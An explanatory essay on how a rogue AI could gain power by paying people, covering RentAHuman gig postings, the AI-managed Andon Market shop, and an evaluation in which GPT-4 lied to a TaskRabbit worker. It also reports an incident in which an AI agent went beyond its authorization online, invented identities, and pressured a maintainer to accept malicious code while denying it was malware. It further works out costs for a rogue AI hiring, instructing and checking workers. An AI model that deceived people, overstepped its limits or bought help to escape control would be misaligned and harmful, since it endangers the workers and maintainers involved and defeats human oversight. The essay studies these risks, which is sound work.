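# Buying Human Labor and Services as a Source of Power for a Rogue AI

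## Two ways for an AI to become more powerful

A rogue AI is an AI system that pursues its own goals and that no person or organization controls. *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors* (2025), a paper on AI agents that hold digital money, uses the term in this sense. A rogue AI might escape from a developer, or somebody might release it on purpose. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), a paper on AI and national security, holds that one person releasing a capable agent without safeguards is enough to cause a loss of control.

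A rogue AI could become more powerful in two ways. The first is a model gain, which is an improvement in what the AI can do by itself, through better weights (the numbers a neural network learns in training that determine how it behaves), more training or better reasoning. The second is purchased capability, which is anything the AI can bring about only because it pays others for work, services, equipment or legal standing. For example, an AI could make a model gain by learning more chemistry, or it could acquire a purchased capability by paying a chemist, without learning any more chemistry itself. The AI's effective power is everything it can bring about by both means together.

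Self-improvement is narrower than model gain because it covers only an AI's own work to make itself, or a successor meant to serve its goals, more capable. Human developers have produced nearly all model gains so far. The legal scholar Salib (2024) observes in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* that standard accounts of AI catastrophe often involve self-improvement. These accounts give less space to what an AI could do with a budget. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) treat the two separately in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*. They point out that money, tools and help from people change how well a system performs without changing its parameters, and that its access to them can grow or shrink over time.

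### The removal test

An AI's purchased abilities are the ones it would no longer have if it lost its money and its accounts with sellers, banks and online platforms while the model stayed the same. Any abilities that remain are its own.

The test leaves the AI one running copy and the hardware that copy needs. A rogue AI may well be renting the machine it runs on. If the test switched that machine off too, the AI would lose every ability at once and we would learn nothing from the result.

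The test sorts abilities by what they depend on now, regardless of how the AI got them. Suppose a rogue AI hires machine-learning engineers, rents computers for a month, trains a better version of itself and then loses all its money. It still has the better version, so the improvement is a model gain even though the AI paid for it.

A well-known episode from the evaluation of GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, illustrates this test. The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, wanted to know whether the model could replicate itself without help. Full replication would have required acquiring capital, renting cloud servers and starting new copies. During the evaluation, the model dealt with a worker on TaskRabbit, a website for hiring people for one-off tasks, to get past a CAPTCHA (a puzzle that websites use to tell people from programs). When the worker became curious, the model claimed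 to have a vision impairment. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) explains that the researchers had supplied the TaskRabbit credentials and explicitly suggested hiring a worker, though the lie was the model's own choice. Early media reports had wrongly presented the episode as an AI spontaneously hiring a human.

Without the credentials, the model would have had no worker to ask, and the puzzle would have gone unsolved. The researchers had in effect paid for the model's ability to get the puzzle solved, but its ability to invent an excuse that suited the conversation was its own. This second ability could matter a good deal even without money. *AI Finds A Way* warns that a system able to talk to people could have great influence if it can convince them to act on its behalf, and an AI that has lost its funds can still try to persuade someone to help for nothing.

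### Five cases

A rogue AI improves the model itself most clearly when it replaces its weights with better ones. It would then reason just as well even if someone emptied its bank account.

An AI can also become more powerful by hiring people, even if its own abilities stay the same. Semafor reported in February 2026 that an AI agent helping to run a convention had noticed that the beer was running low and had paid a human to deliver more. (Startups now run marketplaces where agents can post jobs of this kind.) Without a means of payment, the agent could still have noticed the shortage and written the order, but no beer would have arrived.

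Better tools and prompt setups are a mixed case. A prompt setup is the standing text and surrounding program that tell a model how to work, for instance by making it plan first and check its answers afterwards. By the removal test, a better setup belongs to the AI, because the AI can keep a copy of the file next to its weights and will still reason better after the money is gone. Someone who counts only changed parameters as a model gain would have to class the setup with the money, since it doesn't change the weights. Whether a tool passes the test depends on who runs it. A calculator program on the AI's own machine passes, as does a program the AI pays for once and keeps, but a database that requires a monthly subscription does not.

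Running more copies on rented compute, the processing power that AI systems use, is also a mixed case, but for a different reason. According to *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors*, acquiring compute is a key part of self-replication, and digital money helps an AI do this because it is easy to exchange for goods and services. The extra copies stop running when the AI stops paying rent, so the larger workforce is a purchased capability. But each copy does the AI's own reasoning, exactly as well as the original does, so the AI has bought only quantity. A thousand copies can read a thousand contracts in the time one copy reads one, but if no copy understands contract law, none of the contracts gets a competent reading. This classification doesn't apply to copies on machines that the AI has broken into. *Superintelligence Strategy* imagines an AI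 that spreads itself across scattered data centers, and copies running on stolen capacity would outlast the loss of the AI's money, at least until the owners noticed them.

The remaining case is a paid call to another company's model, in which the rogue AI sends a question over the internet and a stronger model returns an answer for a small fee. The test gives a definite result, since the answers stop when the account closes. The case still seems mixed because the AI has bought thinking. It may use the answer in its own reasoning a moment later, and an outside observer couldn't easily tell which steps it took by itself. If the AI stores the answers, it also keeps that information after the account closes, and if it trains on them, it may achieve a model gain.

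### Omohundro and Bostrom

The distinction is about as old as the modern literature on AI risk. In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2007) argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will have certain "drives", meaning tendencies that will be present unless something explicitly counteracts them. He discusses self-improvement near the start of his argument and acquiring resources at the end, as a separate drive.

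In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a talk on the paper, Omohundro gave separate reasons for an AI to improve itself and to acquire resources. A system that improves its algorithms or its rate of learning will perform better "forever", which makes such a change unusually valuable to it. The change is also unusually risky, because if it subtly altered the system's goals, that would last just as long. Resources (he listed space, time, free energy and matter) are valuable because they make almost any goal easier to reach.

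Omohundro's standard example is a robot whose only goal is to win chess games. In *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), he noted that it would benefit from money for chess books and for "hiring chess tutors". The same tutor, for the same wage, could provide either kind of gain. If the tutor teaches the robot to play endgames, it remains a stronger player after the lessons end, but if the tutor supplies the moves during a game, the robot itself is no stronger than before. Omohundro did not draw this contrast, but he expected the two drives to reinforce each other, as systems use the resources they acquire to improve themselves. He also expected a rational system to divide its resources so that the last unit spent on each of its parts adds equally to its goal. He applied this principle to the parts of a single machine, but it extends naturally to a choice between training and hiring.

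These arguments are all based on what a perfectly rational agent would do. Benson-Tilsen and Soares, who aimed to formalize the case mathematically in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, found it intuitively compelling but primarily philosophical. Salib and others also dispute part of it because they think an AI may have good reasons to avoid improving itself.

Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) divides the subject in another way, by asking how an intellect could exceed the human one. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to the relevant chapter, sets out his three forms:

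- A speed superintelligence does what a human mind can do, only much faster.
- A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects, and it improves when it gains more members or better organization.
- A quality superintelligence carries out intellectual tasks that humans in practice cannot do at all, whatever time they have.

These forms do not correspond neatly to the two ways of gaining power. Improvements to the model matter most for quality. Speed can come from more efficient algorithms, which the AI keeps, or from faster rented chips, which it loses when it stops paying. Money most directly buys growth in numbers, whether through more copies of the AI or more people on a payroll.

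Ordinary companies give some idea of how much adding people can achieve. According to Leo and Pablo's *Collective superintelligence*, Bostrom reserved that term for systems that vastly outperform anything that exists today, so companies don't qualify. *Are corporations superintelligent*, a short explainer, says that a corporation can design every part of a smartphone or sell coffee in thousands of places at once because such work splits into pieces that individual people can handle, but that no number of employees could write an operating system in one minute. *Superintelligence 5* adds that groups spend more effort on communication between their members, and that companies and governments act more slowly than the people in them.

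Bostrom thought that the forms of superintelligence might converge in the long run. They differ in "direct reach", the tasks each can do as it stands, but each could eventually build the others and so come to have the same "indirect reach". Similarly, a large enough organization hired by a rogue AI might one day produce a better model. How long that would take may matter most to anyone trying to stop the AI.

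### The extended-mind objection

The distinction between a rogue AI's own abilities and those of the people it hires is open to doubt. When people describe what a company can do, they include what its staff can do. They say that an airline can fly passengers across an ocean, for example, even though its pilots do the flying. If a company's abilities include those of its employees, it seems arbitrary not to treat a rogue AI's employees the same way.

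The best-known philosophical support for this view comes from a paper on human minds, Clark and Chalmers's *The Extended Mind*. It argues that if part of the world does a job we would call thinking if it happened inside the head, then that part of the world is part of the thinking. The paper describes Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease who writes what he learns in a notebook and looks it up when he needs it. To visit a museum, he finds the address in the notebook and walks there. For Clark and Chalmers, the notebook does for Otto what memory does for other people, and he believed the museum was at that address even before he looked. They see no reason in principle why another person could not play the same part, and they mention a secretary, an accountant and a collaborator.

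Their argument bears on the removal test. "Remove the external component and the system's behavioral competence will drop," they write, just as it would if we removed part of the brain. Removing part of the AI's own network would also reduce its abilities, so a drop in ability after a removal does not prove that the missing part was external.

This is correct, and it means the test can show what an ability depends on but not where the AI ends. But the paper's conditions rule out many purchases as parts of the AI. Otto's notebook counts because he consults it constantly, can easily get at it and trusts it automatically. If he had looked something up once in a book, Clark and Chalmers would be much less inclined to call its contents his belief. For another person to count, they ask for a high degree of trust, reliance and accessibility. An accountant who has kept the AI's books for years might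 meet all of these conditions, while a courier who delivers one crate of beer meets none.

The objection is strongest for lasting relationships, and there it is reasonable to concede the point about wording. Effective power already includes the staff as well as the model. The distinction matters little for judging how much a rogue AI can do today, but it is useful for asking how the AI's power could grow, who would notice and what could take it away. On those questions, the two kinds of gain differ in four ways.

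| | Model gain | Purchased capability |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | May need a long training run; then works at machine speed | Can start once a supplier accepts; then works at the supplier's pace |
| Portability | Goes wherever the model is copied | Stays with the supplier, the account or the contract |
| Secrecy | Can happen with no outsider aware of it | At least one outsider sees some part of it |
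| Withdrawal by others | Requires finding and stopping every copy | A supplier, platform or bank can simply refuse |

Portability is the strongest of these. When a digital system copies itself, the copy has the same skills, but copying a company's manager would not copy its workforce. Clark and Chalmers see some appeal in the idea that real thinking consists of whatever a mind always has with it, but they argue that reliable connection is what matters. An engineer who always carries a slide rule, for example, can count on it as he counts on his memory. A rogue AI might rely on a supplier in much the same way, as long as the supplier remains available.

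Clark and Chalmers also answer the objection that an outside resource can be withdrawn, by pointing out that brains fail too, through injury, sleep or drink. The mere risk of losing a resource therefore cannot show that it lies outside the mind. For a rogue AI, though, it matters that other people decide whether the help continues. A courier, a cloud company or the bank that handles the payment can learn something about the customer and choose to stop, which Otto's notebook cannot do.

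Secrecy is less clear-cut than the table suggests. Salib notes that an AI could improve itself without humans noticing in time, or at all. This is most plausible when the improvement comes from better algorithms or a better prompt setup. A large training run needs many chips, and if the AI rents them, the supplier can see the bill, even without knowing what the chips are doing. An AI that hires people may also go unnoticed, since a courier sees the parcel and an address but may never learn that the customer is an AI.

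The mixed cases resemble one way on some rows of the table and the other way on other rows. A paid call to another model is nearly as fast as the AI's own reasoning, but the company that sells it receives every question and can close the account. Copies on rented machines are also fast, and the AI can restart them with another provider if it can find one and pay, but they run only as long as some provider is willing to host them.

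## Hiring strangers for single tasks

The simplest thing a rogue AI could buy from a person is a single task, such as collecting a parcel or photographing a building, after which the two need never deal with each other again. People have bought this kind of work for years on freelance sites such as TaskRabbit, Fiverr and Upwork. Krook (2026) points out in *The AI Criminal Mastermind* that an AI agent can also use these sites once somebody gives it card details or a login.

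Alexander Liteplo and Patricia Tani opened RentAHuman in February 2026 as a marketplace for AI agents to use as customers. Becher (2026) explains how it works in *At RentAHuman, AI Is the Boss and Humans Are ‘Meatworkers’*. A developer connects an agent to the site through an API (an interface that lets programs send requests directly) or the Model Context Protocol, or MCP (a standard way of connecting AI models to outside tools). The agent can then search for people by location, skills and hourly rate and message one of them, or post a job and wait for applications.

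### One job from start to finish

In March 2026 an AI agent called Lobsty Klawfman hired a man in Mexico for $270 to release a lobster into the sea. *Why Does Every Case of AI Hiring a Human Feel Like a Groveling Publicity Stunt?* (Wilkins, 2026) reports an email exchange with the agent's anonymous human operators, who said that it ran on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet, that it had thought of the stunt by itself, and that they left almost all the decisions to it. The job was trivial, but it involved every step of a purchase, and several steps went badly.

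A customer must first describe the task, and the worker decides whatever the description leaves open. The agent Klawfman expected video of the release and complained when the worker posted still pictures: "We discussed video. These are photographs." Errands are fairly easy to describe well. Another agent, called "Clawdia", asked for someone to hand a man a cold soft drink at a particular door in Barcelona at exactly 19:30, and anyone could tell whether the worker had done it. Expert work is harder to describe. An AI that hires a chemist because it knows too little chemistry may not know what to ask for.

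Next, the customer has to find a worker. Klawfman's operators said it emailed quite a few of about 70 candidates before choosing one, and that they stepped in a few times to make sure the lobster would be in good hands. A task can attract many applicants and still not get done. According to Gadget Review's *Rent-a-Human*, a $40 request to collect a parcel in San Francisco drew 30 applicants, but the parcel was still waiting two days later. An agent can also put people off. According to The Decoder's *Journalist rents out his body to AI agents and earns nothing*, WIRED reporter Reece Rogers hesitated over a $110 delivery job and received ten messages in 24 hours from the agent offering it.

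The two sides then have to agree on terms, but JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026) observes that no legal system recognizes an AI customer as a person. Most agents today have a human user whom a worker could at least try to pursue for unpaid wages, whereas a rogue AI has none. Unless it acts through a company, neither side could easily take the other to court, and both would depend on whatever protection the platform offers.

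On RentAHuman that protection is escrow: the platform holds the customer's money and releases it once the customer approves the work. Escrow lets strangers trade without trusting each other much, but it did not prevent a dispute over payment for the lobster job. Klawfman wrote that the $270 had left escrow, while the worker wrote that he had spent two days on the job without getting paid. The operators insisted they had sent the money and suggested the site was at fault.

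Escrow also doesn't protect workers until the customer accepts their application. In *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, Mehta and Deshkumar (2026) describe how one of them applied for a job that involved following an Instagram page, followed it and sent a screenshot as proof. The customer gained a follower but never accepted the application or paid.

The lobster agent depended on people most when checking the result. It could not view photographs or video, so its operators told it that the footage did not show the moment of release, and it then scolded the worker. Many current models can read images, but a picture may not prove that the task was done. RentAHuman asks workers for photographs with a time stamp or location data, which is good evidence that somebody was in a place but weaker evidence of what they did there. A phone call may leave no evidence at all. Mehta and Deshkumar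 found an automated system that paid people to ring a public library and report its opening hours. A worker could have copied the hours from the library's website instead. The system could have caught this by giving the same job to several people and comparing their answers, but it would have had to pay all of them.

Finally, the customer has to use the result. The worker released the lobster and eventually posted underwater footage of it, but hardly anybody liked the posts. If the operators wanted publicity, they got very little from the completed errand.

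The worker may learn little about the employer. Each job on RentAHuman has a field for the type of customer, and Mehta and Deshkumar found that it was set to "human" on 300 of the 303 postings they collected, including every posting from a program. Customers can also change their display names, and one account posted 20 jobs under the names "User", "Claude" and "AnalogLabor". The worker sees the immediate instructions, the price and usually the place, but not the purpose. Krook compares this to a heist film in which only the mastermind knows the whole plan.

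Some agents are open about being AIs. One offered $90 for the design of a robot shell and explained, "I need a body." The Barcelona request, which Krook reproduces, began "My human David". Thirty-one workers still applied for the robot job, so an AI would not always have to hide what it is. But a rogue AI could choose how much to reveal, and a worker who asked would have no way to check the answer.

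### The cost of a usable result

The price of a job understates its cost to the customer, because some jobs fail and every job takes effort to explain and check. A simple formula takes both into account:

cost of a usable result = (price + cost of instructing and checking) / (chance that the result is usable)

The median price on RentAHuman in Mehta and Deshkumar's study was $25 per worker. Suppose instructing the worker and checking the result costs another $10, and half of all results are usable. Each attempt then costs $35, and a usable result takes two attempts on average, for a total of $70, nearly three times the listed price. The $10 and the 50% are assumptions, since nobody has published measurements of either for AI customers.

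The formula assumes that the AI pays for bad work as well as good. If it can withhold the $25 whenever the work is bad, it pays that sum only once per usable result, and the cost falls from $70 to $45. The workers whose results it rejects then bear the rest of the loss. But checking the work can easily raise the cost. If the AI pays a second stranger $25 to inspect each result, the cost per usable result rises from $70 to $120.

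An AI that needs a result quickly could also hire two people at once. Under the same assumptions, it would spend $70 and have a 75% chance of getting at least one usable result in the time one job takes. Spending more can make up for unreliable workers, at least when the task is cheap and the workers don't interfere with each other.

Retrying a failed task works only if the AI recognizes the failure. Suppose a plan needs five separate errands, each with a 50% chance of success. If the AI notices every failure and tries again, the five errands take ten attempts and cost $350 on average, plus some delay. If it can't recognize failures and goes ahead anyway, all five errands will succeed only 1 time in 32. Accurate checking would therefore help a rogue AI far more than a lower wage.

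### RentAHuman's first weeks

Mehta and Deshkumar, two independent researchers, collected every job publicly visible on RentAHuman on February 20, 2026. They found 303 postings from the site's first weeks, which together offered 12,049 places, each for one worker. They set aside two joke offers of about a million dollars. The remaining prices ranged from $1 to $1,000 per worker, and more than a third were below $10.

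Programs submitted 99 of the postings (32.7%) through API or MCP rather than a web browser. Mehta and Deshkumar call these postings "programmatic" and identified them by the site's identifiers, which differ by channel. They also found other signs of automation among them. One account posted 20 jobs with a median gap of 28 seconds, and some postings included instructions to send results to an address that works only on the customer's own machine.

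None of this proves that an autonomous AI was hiring. A person can write a short script that posts 20 jobs, or approve each request that an agent makes through MCP. The paper acknowledges that it cannot rule out human operators. The count could also be too low, because an AI that uses an ordinary browser looks like a human visitor. The programmatic share fell to about 24% after the launch week, which suggests that some of the early automation came from people trying out the new site.

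The authors each read all the postings separately, compared their judgments and sorted the worrying ones into six classes of abuse.

| Class | Postings | Median price per worker | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credential and account fraud | 8 | $13 | Opening email accounts in bulk |
| Identity impersonation | 4 | $60 an hour | Attending job interviews as somebody else |
| Reconnaissance and verification | 12 | $10 | Taking location-tagged photographs |
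| Social media manipulation | 5 | $1 | Following an account |
| Getting around login checks | 1 | $60 | Helping with one-time passcodes |
| Referral and promotion fraud | 5 | $4 | Joining a crypto exchange through a referral link |

The $25 median comes from all the postings, although the paper's abstract applies it to the abusive ones. Most of the abusive postings were in classes with much lower median prices. The reconnaissance class is also broad and includes the soft drink in Barcelona and the calls to the library, which are harmless in themselves. Mehta and Deshkumar counted them because someone with worse aims could use the same method. The clearest frauds, such as the bulk email accounts and the job interviews, were posted through the web interface, probably by people. The study is therefore better evidence of what strangers will apply to do for money than of what AI agents try to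 buy.

Several of the paper's figures are inconsistent. The text gives 50,953 applications, but the breakdown by channel adds up to 29,953, and only the lower number fits the authors' statement that 5.3% of views led to an application. The six classes contain 35 postings, while a table of screening rules lists 51 abuse cases. The authors report 295 filled places, which is 2.4% of 12,049, but elsewhere they give the fill rate as 0.8%. They also write that 295 of the 303 *postings* were at least partly filled, which cannot be right because they list 168 postings as open.

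By either fill rate, at least 97% of places were empty. This makes the market look worse than it was for a customer who needed only one person, because social media campaigns routinely offered hundreds of places each. Counting by posting gives a fairer picture. Customers had assigned 39 jobs to a worker, partly filled 9 and marked 37 as completed, together 28% of all postings. But 35 of the 37 "completed" jobs had no filled place, and without them the share drops to about 17%. Mehta and Deshkumar suspect that many of those 35 customers took free work in the way their own test had shown. But a customer who gave up and closed the job would have left the same record, so a single test is weak support for this suspicion.

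### Completed jobs and real demand

The number of people offering themselves for hire has grown much faster than the evidence that anyone hires them. In the site's first days, The News International's *Rent-a-Human lets AI agents hire people for real world tasks* cited the site's own figures of more than 81,000 workers and about 80 active agents. By March 11, Becher reported more than 590,000 workers. RentAHuman's home page has since advertised over 787,000 profiles. But people with profiles may not be available to work. Gadget Review reported that only 13% of users had connected the crypto wallet that the site then used to pay people.

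Both available totals for completed jobs come from the founders. Liteplo estimated about 1,000 but said he had no precise way of counting, according to The Daily Star's *Forget gig apps, this platform lets AI agents hire humans*. Tani later told Becher that the site had passed 5,500. Even if a different person did each of those jobs, fewer than 1 in 100 registered workers had completed one.

Becher also reports 11,300 active jobs, but this may be a count of places rather than postings. In February, Mehta and Deshkumar had seen "12,049 total bounties" on the home page when the site was publicly showing 303 postings with exactly 12,049 places in total.

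The company has since claimed more serious business. In *RentAHuman*, a page on the website of the startup investor Y Combinator, which backs the company, the founders describe data collection for AI and robotics firms and an experiment with an AI-managed laundromat. They also claim monthly revenue of $20,000 within two weeks of launch. That is weak evidence of completed work, because RentAHuman sells its workers verified accounts for $9.99 a month, and about 2,000 subscribers would bring in the same sum even if no jobs were completed.

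It is also unclear how much of the demand comes from AI. Rogers found that human founders were closely managing supposedly autonomous agents to promote their startups. In March, Wilkins saw listings for publicity stunts, coding jobs and chores that a person plainly wanted done, including laundry. RentAHuman now addresses human customers directly on its home page and presents an AI agent as one way to choose a worker.

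A rogue AI that needed an errand done would therefore find plenty of applicants on a site like this, and little competition from other agents. It is much less certain how often it would get a good result. Mehta and Deshkumar cite earlier research on an older marketplace, the freelance site Freelancer.com, where about 30% of jobs involved some kind of abuse, such as opening accounts in bulk. The customers in that research were people, but the workers knew them only as names on a screen, and an AI could look the same to them.

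### GPT-4 and the TaskRabbit worker

When GPT-4 hired a worker on TaskRabbit, about three years before RentAHuman opened, researchers had given it a login and suggested that it hire somebody. According to *How the Alignment Research Center Maligned GPT-4*, a critical blog post that reviews the record of the test, they also gave it the details of a debit card with $250 on it. They set the task too, which was narrower than popular accounts suggest. GPT-4 was to get a person to open an account with 2Captcha, a commercial service that solves CAPTCHAs, and send back the login.

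The model lied about having a vision impairment after the worker asked, apparently half joking, whether the customer was a robot. Boing Boing's *GPT 4 hires subcontractors to get around captcha* (2023) reproduces the model's reasoning. When the researchers prompted it to reason out loud, it reasoned that it should not reveal that it was a robot and should make up an excuse. Its reply, which Gizmodo quotes from OpenAI's technical report, also denied that it was a robot.

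GPT-4 had trouble using what it had bought. According to the Alignment Research Center's record, the model thanked the worker and went to the 2Captcha site to log in, where it encountered another CAPTCHA. It decided to delegate the puzzle to another instance of itself, which would have been no better at solving it. A researcher deleted this step and wrote a new one reminding the model that the TaskRabbit worker knew how to solve CAPTCHAs. GPT-4 then returned to the chat and continued from there.

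The episode is good evidence that a 2023 model would lie to a worker when a lie suited its task. But people had supplied the money, the task and the way around the one serious obstacle, so there is little evidence that the model could have planned and completed a purchase alone. Models have improved enormously since then, so that lack of evidence is a poor guide to what a current system could do.

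### Help from people who have not agreed to give it

The lie on TaskRabbit accompanied a real offer of payment, but an AI can also try to get help by deception alone. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, discovered a determined attempt to do this. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs of a cybersecurity exercise with seven models. In 10 of the runs, agents took unauthorized actions on the live internet that affected real people and organizations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 was responsible for 17 of the 19 such actions that AISI counted.

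In the most serious sequence, an agent running on Mythos 5 tried to slip harmful code into a public open-source project, where anyone can read the code and propose changes but a maintainer must approve them. The agent researched the maintainers and invented several identities to pressure one of them into accepting the change. Willison (2026), a programmer who quotes AISI's technical report at length, notes that the agent had apparently picked the project by mistake, believing it was part of the exercise. When a member of the public warned that the code was malware, the agent denied it. It then waited briefly, so that the next review would seem independent, before vouching for the code from a second false account. The maintainer refused the change.

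The conditions of the test made this behavior more likely. AISI gave the agents open access to the internet and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. In a number of runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to believe it could solve the exercise only by going beyond its limits. Willison found the outcome entirely unsurprising under these conditions. But the conditions do not fully explain the behavior, because AISI saw similar behavior in runs where the agent had the instructions it needed, and nobody had asked any agent to deceive people. AISI is also unsure how far the agent understood that the maintainer was real. If it took the maintainer for a character in the exercise, its conduct is weaker evidence of how it would treat people it knew to be real.

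The maintainer had made no agreement with the agent, whereas a hired worker has agreed to do the job, even if the customer hides who it is and what the result is for. The agent wanted an honest reviewer to approve deceptive code, a service that no marketplace lists and that a conscientious maintainer would not sell.

Deception needs no budget, but a failed deception is harder to recover from than a failed paid job. If a courier doesn't turn up, the AI can hire another who has never heard of the first. After the public warning, the maintainer had good reason to distrust anyone who spoke up for the code. The cost formula above does not work in such a case because it assumes that a second attempt is as likely to succeed as the first.

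Payment and deception are also easy to combine. GPT-4 offered real money but lied about what it was. The customer behind the Instagram job promised money and got the work without paying. For ordinary errands, a rogue AI would often do best to pay properly and say little, since a fairly paid courier doesn't need an elaborate story. Krook sees the ability to pay as an advantage of agents over chatbots, which can only persuade. Money would have helped much less with the maintainer, who would have taken the offer of a bribe as a sign that something was wrong with the code.

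## Employing and managing people over months

A rogue AI that keeps the same employee for similar work each week has less to explain than one that hires a new stranger for every errand. After three months in a shop, an employee may also know things the manager never knew, such as which supplier delivers late. An employee can also deal with a leaking pipe or an angry customer without waiting for instructions.

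To compare an employee with a series of strangers, we can add the cost of recruiting and training to the earlier formula and spread it over the jobs the employee does:

cost of a usable result = (recruiting and training / number of jobs + pay per job + instructing and checking per job) / (chance that the result is usable)

In the earlier example, a usable result from strangers cost $70. Suppose an employee costs $500 to recruit and train, earns the same $25 per job, needs $2 worth of instruction and checking each time, and gets 90% of jobs right. (These figures are assumptions too.) Each usable result then costs about $141 if the employee leaves after five jobs, or about $36 if they stay for 100. The employee becomes cheaper than strangers at the 14th job.

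However, an employer also pays for idle hours. If half the hours are idle, the pay per job doubles to $50, and the employee has to do 46 jobs before becoming the cheaper choice. Employment therefore suits an AI that has steady work and can organize it.

Employing people over months also requires more management from the AI. It has to remember what it promised, which rules it set and how each person has worked so far. It has to make sure someone is there when the work needs doing. It also faces the principal-agent problem, the difficulty of getting a hired party to serve the hirer's aims when the hirer cannot see everything that party does. If an employee works badly, the AI can't just pick another name from a list, as it could with a courier. It has to warn the employee, help them improve or dismiss them.

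### Andon Market

Much of the public evidence on how AI systems employ and manage people comes from one startup, Andon Labs, which Lukas Petersson and Axel Backlund founded in 2023. Its stated goal is to demonstrate that AI can hire and manage people, according to News Anyway's *Luna AI Firing Decision Exposes the Passivity Problem at AI-Run Stores* (2026). On April 1, 2026, Andon Labs opened Andon Market, a San Francisco shop that sells books, candles, games and prints. Its manager is Luna, an AI agent that has run on several versions of Anthropic's Claude.

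Andon Labs signed a three-year lease on the premises at $7,500 a month. It gave Luna $100,000, a corporate card, a phone line, email, and access to the internet and the shop's security cameras. According to SFist (2026), Luna's only instructions were to spend less than the $100,000 and turn a profit. Luna then chose the stock, prices and opening hours, and commissioned a mural. In its launch post, quoted in Blooloop's *Andon Market*, Andon wrote that the shop has human staff "because Luna knew that she needed them".

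Luna advertised the jobs on Indeed and held about 20 interviews by video call with its camera off. The calls lasted 5 to 15 minutes, and some applicants received an offer after a single call. Luna turned down computer science and physics students because they had no retail experience. According to Fortune (2026), it first hired two full-time workers. It had hired three people by the time it recommended its first dismissal.

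Luna did not always tell applicants that they were talking to an AI. The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human* quotes Luna as saying that being run by an AI was "not something I'd lead with in a job listing", since it might confuse good applicants and put them off. But when one applicant remarked that the camera was off, Luna replied that it was an AI and had no face. In a similar position, GPT-4 had lied to the TaskRabbit worker. A lie can work for a ten-minute job, but it is much harder to maintain with somebody who comes to work every week.

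### Schedules, leave and authority

Luna made its first serious management error a day after the opening, when it lost the staff schedule and had to email every employee to ask whether someone could come in. Moneywise reports that Luna also arranged for a technician and an Andon staff member to be at the shop early on a Sunday, although the staff member was not working that day.

Luna was also generous with leave. Huxiu's *好想让AI 来取代我的老板，立刻，马上* (2026), a Chinese article on Andon's experiments, reports that Luna and the AI manager of Andon's café in Stockholm approved all 26 leave requests they received. One of Luna's employees asked at short notice for a day off to attend a friend's graduation. Luna asked the other employees to cover the shift, but none could. The employee then thought it would be better to work after all, but Luna insisted on the day off, and the shop stayed closed.

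Another employee, who was saving for a car, asked to work every day in May. Luna asked a few questions and agreed. Huxiu calls such a schedule illegal. TechFeed, a Japanese site summarizing an article from The Decoder, says more cautiously that California can require extra pay for a seventh day in a row. Luna withdrew its approval only after people at Andon Labs stepped in. As the legal employer, Andon Labs would have been liable for any violation.

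Another weakness became clear in June, when John Torous and Jill Noorily, who work in digital psychiatry at a Boston hospital, tried to buy two mugs while Luna was offline. Customers at Andon Market pay by picking up a telephone and talking to Luna. According to The Next Web, the employee on duty could not accept cash, a card or an online payment because nobody had authorized it. The visitors spent about two weeks arranging the purchase by email, and the mugs arrived broken.

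The employee could easily have accepted the payment and written a receipt. A manager benefits from an employee's judgment only if the employee has the authority to act on it. An AI that cannot watch its staff all the time has some reason to keep control of the till, but then the shop cannot sell anything when the AI is not running.

### The first dismissal

According to News Anyway, Luna wrote an attendance policy as part of its employee handbook after the shop opened. Three unexcused late arrivals within 30 days could lead to a formal written warning, and further lateness to shorter hours or dismissal. One employee then arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts, including a Sunday when they worked alone and opened the shop 68 minutes late. TechFeed reports that Luna recorded 6 of these late arrivals and let the other 11 pass.

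Mint's *First time an AI boss fires a human?* quotes the messages. When the employee wrote that they would arrive at 10:45, Luna replied that this was "no problem at all" because the shop was always quiet at that hour. The employee clocked in at 11:08.

Luna had lost track of its own rules. IBTimes UK's *AI Boss Fires Employee for Being Late 17 Out of 23 Shifts* reports that Andon Labs considers poor memory one of the biggest causes of Luna's mistakes, because information drops out of the model's context (the text it can consider at one time). An agent can store a handbook in a file and still go months without using it if nothing prompts it to open the file.

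Andon's staff eventually told Luna to search its memory for the handbook and to consider whether the employee was right for the job. Luna found the rules and proposed a documented verbal warning, reasoning that dismissal would be premature with "no prior formal step on file". Andon Labs then told it that formal conversations with the employee had already taken place. Luna reviewed the record again, this time including misuse of the company card and ignored instructions, and recommended dismissal, with a final written warning and a two-week improvement plan as an alternative. A person carried out the dismissal, as Luna had thought best, according to Pirate Wires' *the first human fired by ai* (2026).

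It is not entirely clear who gave the earlier warnings. The Next Web reports that Luna gave months of progressive warnings and extra training. This conflicts with Luna's statement that the file was empty, and with Andon's earlier report, cited by TechFeed, that its two AI managers had responded to 27 late arrivals without giving any warnings. Andon's staff had probably spoken to the employee themselves. If Luna did give the warnings, it had forgotten both them and the handbook.

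Luna could be strict when it learned of a problem as it happened. After the decision to dismiss, the same employee messaged Luna about leaving the shop mid-shift. Luna replied, "STOP, please do not leave," and told them to turn around if they had already gone. It then checked the front-door camera, saw that the shop was empty with the door open, and reported the incident to "the Board", its name for the people it answers to. Luna could recognize this problem from a single message, but to notice that somebody had been late 17 times, it would have had to compare shifts weeks apart without being prompted.

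Petersson thought a human boss would have fired the employee much sooner. The remaining staff didn't seem to mind Luna's style. One told Pirate Wires that this was the easiest job he had ever had, and called his manager "a damn near non-entity". He was more worried that the shop wasn't making money.

Switching to a newer model did not clearly solve the problem. Luna was running on Claude Opus 4.8 when it recommended the dismissal, but had moved to Claude Fable 5 by July. That month, an employee said they would be half an hour late and then opened the shop 91 minutes late. According to News Anyway, Luna answered "no stress, get here safe" and recorded the matter as "no issue". This single incident is weak evidence of how Fable 5 would manage people in general.

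### The same decision with other models

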